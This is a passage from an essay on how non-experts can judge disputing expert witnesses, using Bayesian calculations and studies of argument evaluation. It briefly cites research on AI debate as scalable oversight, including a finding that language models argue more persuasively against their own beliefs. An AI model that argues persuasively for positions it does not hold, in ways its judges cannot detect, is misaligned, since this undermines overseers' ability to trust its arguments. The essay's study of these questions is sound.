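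Brewer's claim about demeanour is too strong if he means it to hold everywhere. Among the students, who shared an interest and had nothing to buy, a surer and quicker partner usually did have better evidence. This is no great embarrassment to him, since he was writing about courts, and manner in the narrow sense may not have mattered much even to the students. Those who typed messages to each other, with no voices or faces to go by, persuaded their partners about as often as those who sat face to face. (With 39 pairs, the experiment could have missed a small difference.)

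His objection is also weaker against unanswered points than against polish. A better voice would not change whether Keller ever responded to the point about the workmates. But the company could also pay a team to draft an answer to every objection that Keller is likely to raise. Somebody on the team would have to know some toxicology, but that person need not be Moss.

### What is hard to fake

A feature of the exchange is more useful to the listener if it is hard to produce without knowledge. Certainty is the easiest to produce, because anyone can adopt it. Fluency takes practice or a natural gift, but neither requires knowing anything about solvents. A quick reply is easy when the speaker could see the question coming and much harder when she could not. Keller can make it harder to answer without knowledge by asking about something particular to this case, such as a medicine the worker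 takes, and then asking a second question about the answer. Moss may have a rehearsed reply to the first question, but each further one makes it more likely that she will have to rely on what she knows.

An answer that addresses the question is harder to produce than a fluent one, but this helps only listeners who remember the question. The hardest performance to fake is a series of specific answers to specific objections from an opponent who knows the field and has time to respond to each answer. A bluffer would then have to fool Keller as well as the listener, or at least leave Keller unable to explain what was wrong. This is close to what Goldman had in mind and supports his ranking, but his example leaves out some of these conditions. His novice hears one expert rebut objections and the other fail to, but does not learn whether the objections were predictable or whether there was time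 to reply.

Even then, a speaker's willingness to bluff depends on their conscience. If Keller will not offer a reply she thinks is bad, and Moss will, Moss will leave fewer points unanswered even if they both know the same amount. The listener might get some idea of this difference by noticing whether either of them ever says "I don't know", and about what.

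## How far a better performance should shift belief

Suppose the listener decides that Moss did better in the exchange. He can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how much more he should trust her. The rule is easiest to use with odds. If he thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that Moss knows more toxicology than Keller, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. Then:

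Odds that Moss knows more, after the exchange = odds before the exchange × P(Moss wins if she knows more) ÷ P(Moss wins if Keller knows more)

The two probabilities at the end form the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a win for Moss is if she is the better expert than if Keller is. If the ratio is 1, the win should not change his belief. "Winning" here means doing better in Goldman's dialectical sense, and for now the listener always sees correctly who won. The probabilities below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

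### Equal and unequal debating skill

If Keller and Moss are equally skilled debaters, the better expert might win 75 per cent of their exchanges. Moss would then be three times as likely to win if she knows more than Keller (75 per cent) as if she knows less (25 per cent). A listener who began with even odds and then sees Moss win should be 75 per cent confident that she knows more. But if he began by thinking it 4 to 1 that Keller knew more, perhaps because Keller has studied solvents for twenty years, Moss's win should reduce those odds to 4 to 3, and he should still think Keller probably knows more.

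Now suppose that Moss is a trained debater and Keller is not. Moss wins 90 per cent of the time when she knows more and 70 per cent when she knows less. The ratio for a win is 90/70, or 1.29, which raises the listener's confidence that she knows more from 50 to only 56 per cent. If she loses, he should become 75 per cent confident that Keller knows more, since Moss loses 30 per cent of the time when she knows less and only 10 per cent when she knows more. A skilled debater's defeat is therefore better evidence than her victory, because she usually wins whether or not she knows more.

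| Illustrative case | Moss wins if she knows more | Moss wins if Keller knows more | Chance that Moss knows more, after she wins | Chance that Moss knows more, after she loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Moss trained, knowledge matters less | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Moss trained, knowledge matters as much as before | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |

The last row uses the Elo formula from chess, which turns a difference in skill into a chance of winning. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses Elo ratings for language models that argue for opposing answers. If Moss's rating is *d* points above Keller's, she wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 75 per cent chance corresponds to a lead of about 191 points, so superior knowledge gives that lead in the equal case. Suppose Moss's training adds another 191. She is then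 382 points ahead if she knows more, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, and level with Keller if she knows less, with a 50 per cent chance. The ratio is 1.8 in Moss's favour if she wins and 5 in Keller's if she loses. With equal skill it was 3 either way, and in both cases the two ratios multiply to 9. More training moves them further apart, towards 1 for a win and 9 for a loss.

This assumes that training and knowledge simply add up, which may be wrong. The language models did better when they argued for the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for the stronger debaters, so a difference in knowledge may show more clearly when both speakers are skilled. It may also not show at all. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models contests between AI systems of unequal ability. In its model, a player's rating at a game such as debate rises with general ability only between two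 plateaus. On the lower plateau the player is incompetent at the game, and on the upper one extra ability makes no difference. If both toxicologists know more than enough to handle anything that comes up in an hour, knowing more may not help either of them win.

### Models of persuasion in court

Economists have built similar models of lawsuits. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001), each side's success depends on who was at fault and how much effort each side puts in. Whether the outcomes are just depends on how decisive effort is relative to fault. The question in the table is much the same, with knowledge in place of fault and debating skill in place of effort.

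Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, also model the audience, in their case a court. It starts with a prior probability of guilt and revises it by a likelihood ratio, which grows as the plaintiff's evidence gets stronger relative to the defendant's. The court doesn't know how much either side spent on its evidence and doesn't try to infer it. In the simplest version of one of their formulas, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A company that spends three times as much as the worker would therefore win 75 per cent of the time, as often as the better expert did above, but because of its money rather than its witness's knowledge.

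Skaperdas and Vaidya defend this as a reasonable approximation of how audiences behave. The listener can judge better than the court in their model by asking how often Moss has testified and who prepared her. If the answers suggest that she is a trained debater, he should use a ratio closer to 1.29 than to 3.

### Errors by the listener and by the better expert

The listener may misjudge who won, and the better expert may be wrong about the solvent. Suppose the two experts have equal debating skill, the better expert wins 75 per cent of the time, and she is right in 80 per cent of disputes. Suppose also that the listener identifies the winner 70 per cent of the time. He favours the better expert if she wins and he sees it, or if she loses and he wrongly thinks she won, which happens in 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 60 per cent, of cases. The expert he favours is then right about the solvent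 in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56 per cent, of cases.

Treating each link as a mix of certainty and coin tosses gives the same result more simply. A listener who is right 70 per cent of the time does as well as one who sees the truth 40 per cent of the time and tosses a coin the other 60. The 75 per cent link works half the time and the 80 per cent link works 60 per cent of the time, and each is otherwise a coin toss. A coin toss at any link makes the final answer a coin toss, so the chain carries information only when all three links work, which happens in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, of cases. The final probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12, or 56 per cent. This is why the edges over chance multiply, and why three fairly good links together give only weak evidence. When Moss is the trained debater in the second row of the table, the listener ends up only 52 per cent confident in her conclusion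 if he thinks she won, and 53 per cent confident in Keller's if he thinks she lost.

The calculation assumes that mistakes at one link are unrelated to mistakes at the others. If the worse expert wins only narrowly, the listener may have to guess who won those exchanges but identify the winner 77 per cent of the time in the rest. He is still right about the winner 70 per cent of the time overall, but he now favours the better expert in 70 per cent of cases instead of 60, and his final probability rises to 62 per cent. If the worse expert's wins are instead showy, he may recognise 90 per cent of them but only 63 per cent of the better expert's. His overall accuracy is again 70 per cent, but he favours the better expert only half the time, so listening doesn't help him tell which expert is better.

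*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that human judges who read debates between AI systems about COVID-19 claims were right 70.1 per cent of the time, which is better than 56 per cent. That figure measures the whole process, from reading the debate to reaching the correct answer. But most people already know something about COVID-19, so these judges probably knew more about their topic than the listener does.

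### Which speaker gets which case

Nothing so far depends on how the speakers came before the listener, but in court this matters. In a 1984 article, revisited in Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, George Priest and Benjamin Klein hypothesised that litigated disputes are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. Parties who can foresee the result tend to settle. If Moss were plainly out of her depth, the company might have settled before the listener ever heard her. The listener may therefore see mostly close contests, in which the better expert wins less than 75 per cent of the time.

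The way companies choose speakers can weaken the evidence from a win even more. Suppose a company with a strong case can hire a toxicologist who knows more than Keller, debates about as well and wins 75 per cent of the time. If its case is weak, the best toxicologists turn it down, and it hires a brilliant debater who knows less than Keller but wins 70 per cent of the time. The listener can't tell which kind of witness he is watching. The ratio for a win is then 75/70, or 1.07, and a win should raise his confidence that the witness knows more than Keller from 50 to 52 per cent. If the brilliant debater wins 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.94 and a win should lower his confidence to 48 per cent. A win is evidence against a speaker's expertise whenever the debaters hired for weak cases win more often than the experts hired for strong ones.

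If the listener can recognise a trained debater, her win is again evidence for her case, but her presence is evidence against it. Suppose companies use trained debaters in 80 per cent of their weak cases and 20 per cent of their strong ones. When the listener learns that Moss is a trained debater, his confidence in her case should drop from 50 to 20 per cent, and her win should raise it only to 24 per cent.

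How often this happens is hard to say. Callister, Granato and Pang, in *Expert Asymmetry*, argue that defendants will systematically outspend plaintiffs on expert witnesses when the plaintiff's lawyer works for a share of the winnings and has to pay the experts upfront. They base their model on a decade of securities class actions. This is some reason to expect more polish on the defendant's side, but not particularly in the weaker cases.

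Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a biased jury that mistakes selectively produced statistical evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. Debating skill might similarly cancel out if both sides hired the best speakers available, but it would not if one side could afford much better ones.

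If a speaker's record is bad enough, a listener who knows it can treat the speaker's support for a claim as evidence against that claim. The method in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) combines the opinions of a group of language models, some of them adversaries. It ignores their prose, counts which answer each model endorsed, and weights each model by its reliability on questions with known answers. An untrustworthy model can get a negative weight, so that its rejection of an answer counts in the answer's favour.

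### Several signs from one performance

The listener may have noticed that Moss left nothing unanswered and also that she replied quickly. The listener can multiply the likelihood ratios for these two observations only if the observations are independent of each other, given who knows more.

Goldman argues that if one expert believes a claim, and a second is equally likely to follow her whether the claim is true or false, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence for it. He calls the second expert a "non-discriminating reflector". An expert who follows 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, is no more informative than one who always does.

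A quick reply can be a non-discriminating reflector of a win. Suppose the toxicologists have equal skill and Moss replies quickly in 80 per cent of the exchanges she wins and 40 per cent of those she loses, whoever knows more. She will then be quick 70 per cent of the time if she is the better expert and 50 per cent if she is not. Her quickness alone has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which justifies 58 per cent confidence. If the listener multiplied this by the ratio of 3 for her win, he would get 4.2, or 81 per cent. The correct answer is still 75 per cent, because once he knows she won, her quickness is no further evidence that she is the better expert. He would make the same mistake if he counted ten good replies as ten pieces of evidence when one week of coaching produced them all.

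An extra sign can lower how confident the listener should be. Suppose he thinks Moss is equally likely to be untrained (the first row of the table) or trained (the second row). When she wins, he should be 63 per cent confident that she knows more. If he then realises that only a trained debater could be so smooth, his confidence should drop to 56 per cent. A halting win by a clearly untrained speaker would justify 75 per cent.

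Speakers can also present a case better when they don't believe it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a judge model comparing pairs of arguments rated those that language models made against their own prior beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The models also tended to cite more evidence when arguing against their beliefs. Belief is not the same as knowledge, and people may differ from language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that every attractive feature of an argument has a likelihood ratio above 1.

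### What someone would have to measure

To replace the invented numbers, a researcher would first need a measure of knowledge that does not depend on debating, such as an exam set by other toxicologists. She could then measure how often the better-informed speaker wins, separately for trained and untrained speakers. She could also borrow a technique from the work on language models, where each pair of models debated each question twice, swapping answers the second time, so that neither model won just by getting the answer that was easier to defend, though people may find it harder than language models to argue for a side they reject.

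The researcher would also have to know how often the better expert is right when two experts disagree. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the strongest language model chose the correct answer from two options on 88 per cent of questions about a text it could read, 84 per cent of questions without a text and 71 per cent of questions that included images. These figures are close to the invented 80 per cent. But they cover all the questions in the tests, and experts disagree mostly about the hard ones, where the better expert is probably right less often. The researcher can measure how often the better expert is right in a disagreement only from disputes that someone later settles.

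She would also need to know how well listeners identify the winner, how each side picks its speakers, and how often the signs of knowledge appear together. The selection of speakers may be the hardest to study, because lawyers have little reason to reveal which witnesses they rejected.

Even good estimates would go out of date if speakers adapted to them. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) notes that Bayesian models treat the expert as a source of data with no strategy of her own, while game-theoretic models allow for strategy but assume that everyone agrees on how the expert's observations relate to the facts. At the time, according to the survey, nobody had combined the two. The calculations above are Bayesian, so they leave out strategy. If Moss learns that the listener counts unanswered objections, she will answer every one, and the ratio for doing so will fall.

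Other models test experts' predictions instead of their arguments. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *Comparative testing of experts*, prove that a simple test based on reputation can always identify which of two experts is informed, to any desired precision, within a fixed time. That test needs a run of predictions, and the listener has only Keller's claim that the worker will regain some feeling within a year. Barreras and colleagues (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, need only one outcome, but their method relies on a contract that a juror can't offer. The contract pits the experts' forecasts against each other and uses each expert's uncertainty about what the other knows, so that informed experts accept it and uninformed ones refuse.

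## How well non-experts tell strong arguments from weak ones

The calculations in the last section assumed that the listener had a 70 per cent chance of correctly seeing which toxicologist did better. That figure was invented, but experiments on how people judge arguments give some indication of whether it is too high. In most of these experiments, researchers give people one argument at a time and ask how good it is, or see whether it changes their minds, rather than asking who won an exchange. But someone who can't tell a good argument from a bad one will probably also struggle to tell a real answer to an objection from one that only looks like an answer.

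### Everyday subjects

People do fairly well when the subject is familiar. For *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments*, Schellens, Šorm and colleagues (2017) interviewed 108 Dutch people with no training in argumentation about claims, for example that the government should tax fattening snacks more heavily. Each participant worked with one type of argument, such as argument from authority or from analogy. They first made up a strong and a weak argument of that type, then ranked several ready-made ones and explained the ranking. No ranking counted as correct, so the results can't be compared with chance, and the evidence is the reasons people gave.

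All 24 people who judged arguments from authority considered whether the source was an expert on the subject, and 22 considered whether the source was trustworthy. One participant was unimpressed that three famous footballers favoured nuclear energy, because they didn't specialise in it. Of the 20 people who ranked causal arguments, 19 considered whether the alleged cause was enough to produce the effect. Theorists of argument recommend much the same tests, but people may not apply them without prompting. In an earlier study that Schellens and colleagues cite, only 11 per cent of secondary-school pupils' comments on causal arguments used a test specific to such arguments.

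Failing these tests also makes an argument less persuasive. In experiments summarised by Schellens and colleagues, readers were generally less willing to accept a claim when the argument for it relied on an untrustworthy source, a poor analogy or too few examples. However, a source's lack of expertise, which matters when choosing between experts, did not always lower acceptance, possibly because the experimenters had made the difference in expertise too subtle.

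Other researchers have asked whether people shift their beliefs by sensible amounts. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford analyse everyday arguments with Bayes' rule, which makes a strong argument one that should change a reader's degree of belief a good deal. Zenker (2012), in *The Explanatory Value of Cognitive Asymmetries in Policy Controversies*, reports an experiment in which they and a colleague combined strong and weak evidence with reliable and unreliable sources. Participants' belief in the conclusion depended on both, and a reliable source seemed to multiply the effect of the evidence instead of adding a fixed amount to it. If the listener behaves like these participants, trusting Moss will make her strong arguments count for more with him, provided he can see that they are strong.

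### Arguments a reader can test

Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, studied problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

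In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris answered this problem and two similar ones, and after each one read a short printed argument by an earlier participant. They had to supply the answers themselves, so a lucky guess was unlikely. Students with the wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while students with the right answer who read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35.

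Trouche and colleagues used a second problem to check that people were responding to the logic of an argument and not to its wording. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they have not been told whether Linda is married. Of 166 people who gave this wrong answer, 39 per cent switched after reading an argument like the one above, and nearly all of those who switched could then explain the answer themselves. None of the 19 who had been right switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer.

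Trouche and colleagues then changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. The puzzle didn't give enough information to answer this, so the argument for "yes" failed. Of the 26 people who had answered correctly, only one changed her mind after reading that argument.

The printed arguments did not show how confident their authors were, and participants who felt surest of their wrong answer were no harder to convince than the others. Confidence also mattered little in live discussion. When 98 Swiss students worked on the Linda problem, 22 per cent of those in the analysis solved it alone and 63 per cent solved it after discussing it in groups of three to five. Eleven groups had at least one member who began with the right answer. All eleven adopted that answer, although in four of them somebody else was the most confident.

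Discussion did much better than a single printed argument, which convinced fewer than half of the people who needed it. One likely reason is that members of a group can object and hear the argument again in different words. The listener cannot interrupt Moss, and he hears her answer Keller's objections, which may not be his own.

### Producing and evaluating arguments

The psychologist Hugo Mercier, one of the three researchers behind these experiments, has a general theory that would explain their results. He thinks people are much better at evaluating other people's arguments than at producing their own. In an interview with Prosocial World (2018), he and the anthropologist Dan Sperber say that people are "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons but much more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's. On this view, the more real disagreement a discussion contains, the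 more time people spend evaluating and the better the result. That sounds encouraging for a layperson listening to two experts who contradict each other.

There is a good deal of evidence for it besides the bat and the ball. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when the members could discuss it, and spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* cites studies in which even very young children were more persuaded by strong arguments than by weak ones. The Dutch interviews fit too. Only six of the 20 people assigned causal arguments managed to make up a strong one and a weak one, but 19 applied a sensible test when they ranked other people's. (Some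 may just have misunderstood the first task, since many people's "weak" argument was an argument against the claim.)

But Mercier's claim is comparative, and someone can be better at evaluating arguments than at producing them and still be bad at both. The students who missed the answer to the bat-and-ball problem could confirm it in seconds by adding 5 cents to $1.05. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge, repeating an older condition, that a correct answer can win over a group only if the other members know enough to recognise it. They describe a study in which discussion worsened the answers of 13-year-olds who had to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation, a distinction they had presumably never met.

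A correct answer can fail to persuade people even when they can check it. Trouche and colleagues gave 151 French ten-year-olds three arithmetic problems to solve, first alone and then, for two of them, in groups. In one, a collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has made €20, but many people answer €10, because buying the stamp back for more than he sold it for looks like a loss. When a child in the group already had the right answer, the group adopted it in 8 of 13 cases on the stamp problem, compared with 14 of 15 on the other two. On the stamp problem, groups often went with the most confident children even when those children were wrong.

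The children who got €20 had added and subtracted correctly, but Trouche and colleagues suspect that they couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer. This is worrying for a listener who relies on rebuttals, because a rebuttal has to give that explanation. Keller may be right about the solvent and still be unable to explain, in words the listener can follow, where Moss goes wrong.

### Proofs

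Mathematical proofs ought to be a favourable case, because a reader can check one without a laboratory. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden gave eight undergraduates, all studying mathematics or preparing to teach it, four arguments written by other students and asked whether each one proved a theorem. They concluded that the students had a very limited ability to tell proofs from non-proofs, perhaps more limited than the students or their teachers realised, and tended to look at surface features. The sample was very small, but Weber (2008) writes that research finds the same weakness in mathematics majors and mathematics teachers.

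The theorem was that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*, where *n* is a whole number. Here is a flawed attempt at a proof, invented for illustration. Suppose 3 divides *n*. Then *n* = 3*k* for some whole number *k*, so *n*² = 9*k*² = 3(3*k*²), and 3 divides *n*². Each step is correct and the argument looks like a proof, but it proves the converse of the theorem, that if 3 divides *n*, then 3 divides *n*².

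A correct proof that 3 divides *n* whenever it divides *n*² can start with an *n* that 3 does not divide. Such a number is either 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2, and its square is 9*k*² + 6*k* + 1 or 9*k*² + 12*k* + 4. Both squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so 3 does not divide *n*².

A reader who checks only the algebra will accept both arguments. To reject the first, the reader also has to ask whether the lines together prove the intended claim. The viewers who missed the politician's dodge in Rogers and Norton's experiments made a similar mistake. They heard a fluent answer and lost track of what the moderator had asked.

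### Scientific texts

In her dissertation, von der Muehlen compared 20 first-year psychology students with 20 scientists, who were postdocs in psychology or doctoral students close to finishing. They read two texts about smoking in which most of the arguments were sound, but five in each text contained a fallacy such as a contradiction or a circular explanation. One circular explanation was that some people react more sensitively to nicotine because they are more susceptible to it. Participants marked each statement plausible or implausible, so guessing would be right half the time. They thought aloud while reading one of the texts, and von der Muehlen used their remarks to classify how they had reached their judgments.

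| | Students | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound argument | 81% | 85% |
| Rejected a weak argument | 58% | 76% |
| Matched a weak argument to the right fallacy | 39% | 60% |
| Judged by intuition | 44% | 27% |
| Judged by whether the reason supported the claim | 12% | 47% |

The students accepted 81 per cent of the sound arguments but also 42 per cent of the weak ones, so the likelihood ratio when a student finds an argument plausible is 81/42, or about 1.9. A student who began with even odds that an argument was sound should be only 66 per cent confident after finding it plausible. For a scientist the ratio is 85/24, or about 3.5, which justifies 78 per cent confidence. A student's rejection is better evidence than a student's acceptance. Its ratio is 58/19, or about 3.1, which justifies 75 per cent confidence that the argument is weak.

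People can recognise a circular explanation without knowing anything about nicotine, so the students seem to have failed partly because they didn't check for circularity. Participants were right 90 per cent of the time when they judged an argument by whether its reason supported its claim, and 75 per cent of the time when they didn't. Scientists spent about 34 seconds on each statement, and students about 24. But comparing the two groups doesn't show that scientific training teaches people to check arguments, because people who are good at it may be more likely to become scientists.

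Even when students do check an argument, they may overlook whether its premises support its conclusion. In an earlier study by Shaw that von der Muehlen reviews, students were far more likely to object that a premise or conclusion was false than that the premise failed to support the conclusion. When von der Muehlen asked her own students to label the five parts of a complete argument, they correctly identified the warrant, which explains why the evidence supports the claim, only 25 per cent of the time. Guessing among five labels would give about 20 per cent.

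This is a problem for the listener, because Keller and Moss agree that two men at the same bench are healthy but disagree about what follows from that. If he is like Shaw's students, he will ask whether the men are healthy and, once satisfied, will count the point in Moss's favor.

### Checking the decisive step

Whether people can tell strong arguments from weak ones depends mostly on whether they can check an argument's decisive step, and whether they do. The subject matters less than one might expect. The bat-and-ball problem and the theorem about 3 are both elementary mathematics, but the decisive step in the first is an addition, while in the second it is a judgment about what a chain of algebra has established. Likewise, people can judge a footballer's opinion of nuclear power because they know roughly what footballers know. They would find a chemist's opinion much harder to judge,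 because they would have to know how far training in chemistry prepares someone to judge reactors.

In the toxicologists' dispute, the listener can check Keller's error about the hours of exposure by redoing the sum, as with the price of the ball. Moss's point about the healthy workmates is more like the theorem.

Experts also tend to stop disputing the steps that a listener can check. A sensible expert corrects a multiplication error before she speaks, and if Keller misses one, she will probably concede it once Moss points it out, since denying it would make her look foolish. The points on which two competent toxicologists still disagree after an hour are therefore mostly ones the listener can't check. Von der Muehlen's students averaged about 70 per cent when they judged sound arguments and blunt fallacies on a familiar subject. Listeners would probably do worse on the points that still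 divide Keller and Moss.

### Easy texts

Plain language can make laypeople forget how much of an argument they can't check. In *The Seduction of Easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) gave laypeople medical arguments that were either easy or hard to understand. Those who read the easy versions agreed more with the claims and were more willing to rely on their own judgment of them. Scharrer and other colleagues later found that readers of popular articles were more confident in their own judgments, and felt less need to consult an expert, than readers of articles written for specialists.

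This reaction is partly reasonable, because someone who understands a claim is better able to judge it than someone who doesn't. But plain language only makes Moss's esoteric statements easier to understand, and the listener still can't check them.

The effect can also favour the wrong speaker. Suppose Keller thinks the evidence is complicated and explains the complications, while Moss leaves them out. The listener will find Moss easier to follow and may feel more confident in judging her argument, although she has told him less of what he needs to know.

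### Prior belief

The listener has no reliable opinion about toxicology, but he may still believe, for example, that chemical companies usually deserve the blame. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, measured how much such beliefs affect judgments of arguments. They asked 152 Americans how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal. Each participant then rated one 75-word argument about each claim on a scale from 1 to 6. Some of the arguments were good, some contained a point against their own conclusion, and some relied mainly on the endorsement of a politician, a celebrity or an organisation.

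Participants rated good arguments an average of 0.79 points higher than inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones 0.66 points higher than appeals to authority. But they also preferred arguments that agreed with their own beliefs. Ratings differed by 1.95 points between the two ends of the belief scale, more than the 1.45 points between good arguments and appeals to authority.

On these averages, someone with the strongest possible opinion would rate an inconsistent argument for her own side about 1.2 points above a good argument for the other side. Belief moved the ratings of all three kinds of argument by about the same amount, so partisans could still tell better arguments from worse ones on the same side. But the listener has to compare Keller with Moss, who are on opposite sides, and the bias distorts that comparison most.

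Later work has found the same pattern. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones, but ratings differed by about 1.2 points between the two ends of the belief scale. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found in two experiments with 840 British adults that people favourable to immigrants and people opposed to them rated identical arguments about immigration differently. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports the same bias in language models that judge arguments.

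The claim that belief matters more than quality depends on what the researchers compared. They compared the full range of belief with the gap between particular kinds of argument, and worse arguments would have made the effect of quality look larger. Letting belief affect the rating can also be rational. A listener with good independent evidence that the solvent is harmless is right to suspect a hidden flaw in an argument that it is harmful. But the participants in the 2025 study had a narrower task, and they should have been able to recognise that an argument for their own side was badly supported.

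Belief interfered much less with judgment in Trouche and colleagues' experiments, where people who were sure of a wrong answer gave it up as readily as those who had doubts. This may be because one short argument settled the question and participants could check it themselves. Arguments about abortion or gun control are rarely so conclusive, which leaves more room for opinion. Deans-Browne and colleagues observe that people rely more on their beliefs as a reasoning task becomes more complex. The listener's task is usually complex, so he should expect his opinion of chemical companies to influence him more when Moss discusses nerve damage than when she corrects a sum.

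A listener may be able to reduce the distortion a little. In an experiment by Hoeken and van Vugt that von der Muehlen describes, people asked to defend a claim evidently knew the proper tests for analogies and expert opinions, but applied them only to arguments against it. A listener who already leans towards Moss could therefore ask how he would have reacted to each of her replies if Keller had made it. That might stop him from excusing a reply he can see is bad, but it won't help with replies he can't judge.

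## When skill in debate and knowledge come apart

Suppose the listener sets aside his opinion of chemical companies, keeps track of every question, and correctly sees that Moss answered more of Keller's points than Keller answered of hers. Moss may still be better at answering objections than at toxicology. A trained debater's win is weak evidence that she knows more, and Levy thinks it is almost no evidence in the disputes where laypeople most need help.

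### Prepared advocates

Levy objects that a convincing rebuttal shows only familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill. If so, an industry's advocates can produce one as well as an expert can. For example, someone whose job is to deny that human activity is warming the climate may hear the same few objections every week and have a polished answer to each after a year. A climate scientist has spent that year on research and may be hearing some of the advocate's arguments for the first time. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He thinks disputes about climate change very likely persist partly because both sides seem to laypeople to have good arguments and replies.

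Levy credits the point about rebuttals to Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, which is about what Guerrero calls strategic expertise contexts. In these, both parties know that one is an expert and the other is not, and their interests differ enough to give the layperson some reason for distrust. Philosophers who write about testimony usually start from cases like a stranger giving directions, who has no special knowledge and no motive to mislead. A doctor, by contrast, may be trying to persuade a patient that a bad outcome was unavoidable. Her expertise makes her more likely to know the truth, but it also makes it harder for the patient to check what she says.

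Guerrero's cases can be harder for the listener than ones where the debater knows no toxicology, because Moss may really be an expert. She would then know which weaknesses in the company's case to avoid discussing, and which bad replies Keller would struggle to expose in a sentence. The listener could be right that Moss knows more and still be wrong to infer that her conclusion is true, since she may be using her knowledge to defend something she doesn't believe.

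### Does choosing an expert take expertise?

Levy extends the complaint to all five of Goldman's sources of evidence. Both sides of a lasting dispute usually have credentials. Campaigners who spread doubt about science found an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Agreement among experts counts for less if they merely copy one another, but only someone who knows a field can judge how much its members ought to defer to one another. Climate sceptics have financial interests, but climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Levy thinks money affects the scientists less directly, but he doubts that a novice who seriously wondered whom to trust could establish this.

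Levy says that novices who apply these criteria are like "epistemic trespassers", which is what philosophers call experts who give opinions on questions outside their fields. A specialist in how viruses evolve knows how to weigh evidence, but she is not a reliable judge of whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs, and a novice is probably worse. According to Levy, people do use the criteria, but only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a sceptical news channel will trust its guests. Both are responding to credentials, so credentials can't show which of them is trusting well.

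This argument is strongest for disputes that have lasted. Levy remarks that when experts' records are easy to understand, disputes about them tend not to persist, so a useful criterion will usually have settled the matter already. That seems right about climate change, where both sides have had decades to prepare. But the dispute about the worker's feet is an hour old, and nobody has had the chance to settle it by noticing that Keller has no answer about the healthy workmates. Two doctors who disagree at a bedside probably haven't rehearsed their arguments either. In cases like these, a layperson may still learn something new from an unanswered objection.

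### What the listener can still learn

Goldman could reply that dialectical superiority excludes mere debating skill by definition, but the listener would still need a way to tell the two apart. If Moss and a well-briefed actor would give the same answers, the listener can't tell from the answers which of them he is hearing. He needs other evidence, such as who prepared the speaker.

A better reply is that the cue still separates speakers with little familiarity or skill from the rest, as Levy grants. An invented example shows how much this helps. A listener thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a speaker is an expert, a 25 per cent chance that she is a well-briefed advocate with no real expertise, and a 25 per cent chance that she is a bluffer who knows almost nothing. Experts and advocates do well in 90 per cent of exchanges, and bluffers in 10 per cent.

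If the speaker does well, the listener's confidence that she is an expert should rise from 50 to 64 per cent. The whole gain comes from nearly ruling out a bluffer, since an expert is still twice as likely as an advocate. If Levy is right that advocates outshine experts, and advocates always do well while experts do so only 60 per cent of the time, the listener's confidence should rise only to 52 per cent. With the original figures, he would learn more from a bad performance, which should make him 75 per cent confident that the speaker is a bluffer.

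Another reply is that bluffing can put a speaker's reputation at risk. Some theorists of argument point out that an expert who gives an opinion in public stakes her reputation on it, so citizens can hold her to account. If a bluff would earn Moss £5,000 and exposure would cost her £100,000 in future work, she loses money on average by bluffing whenever the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent.

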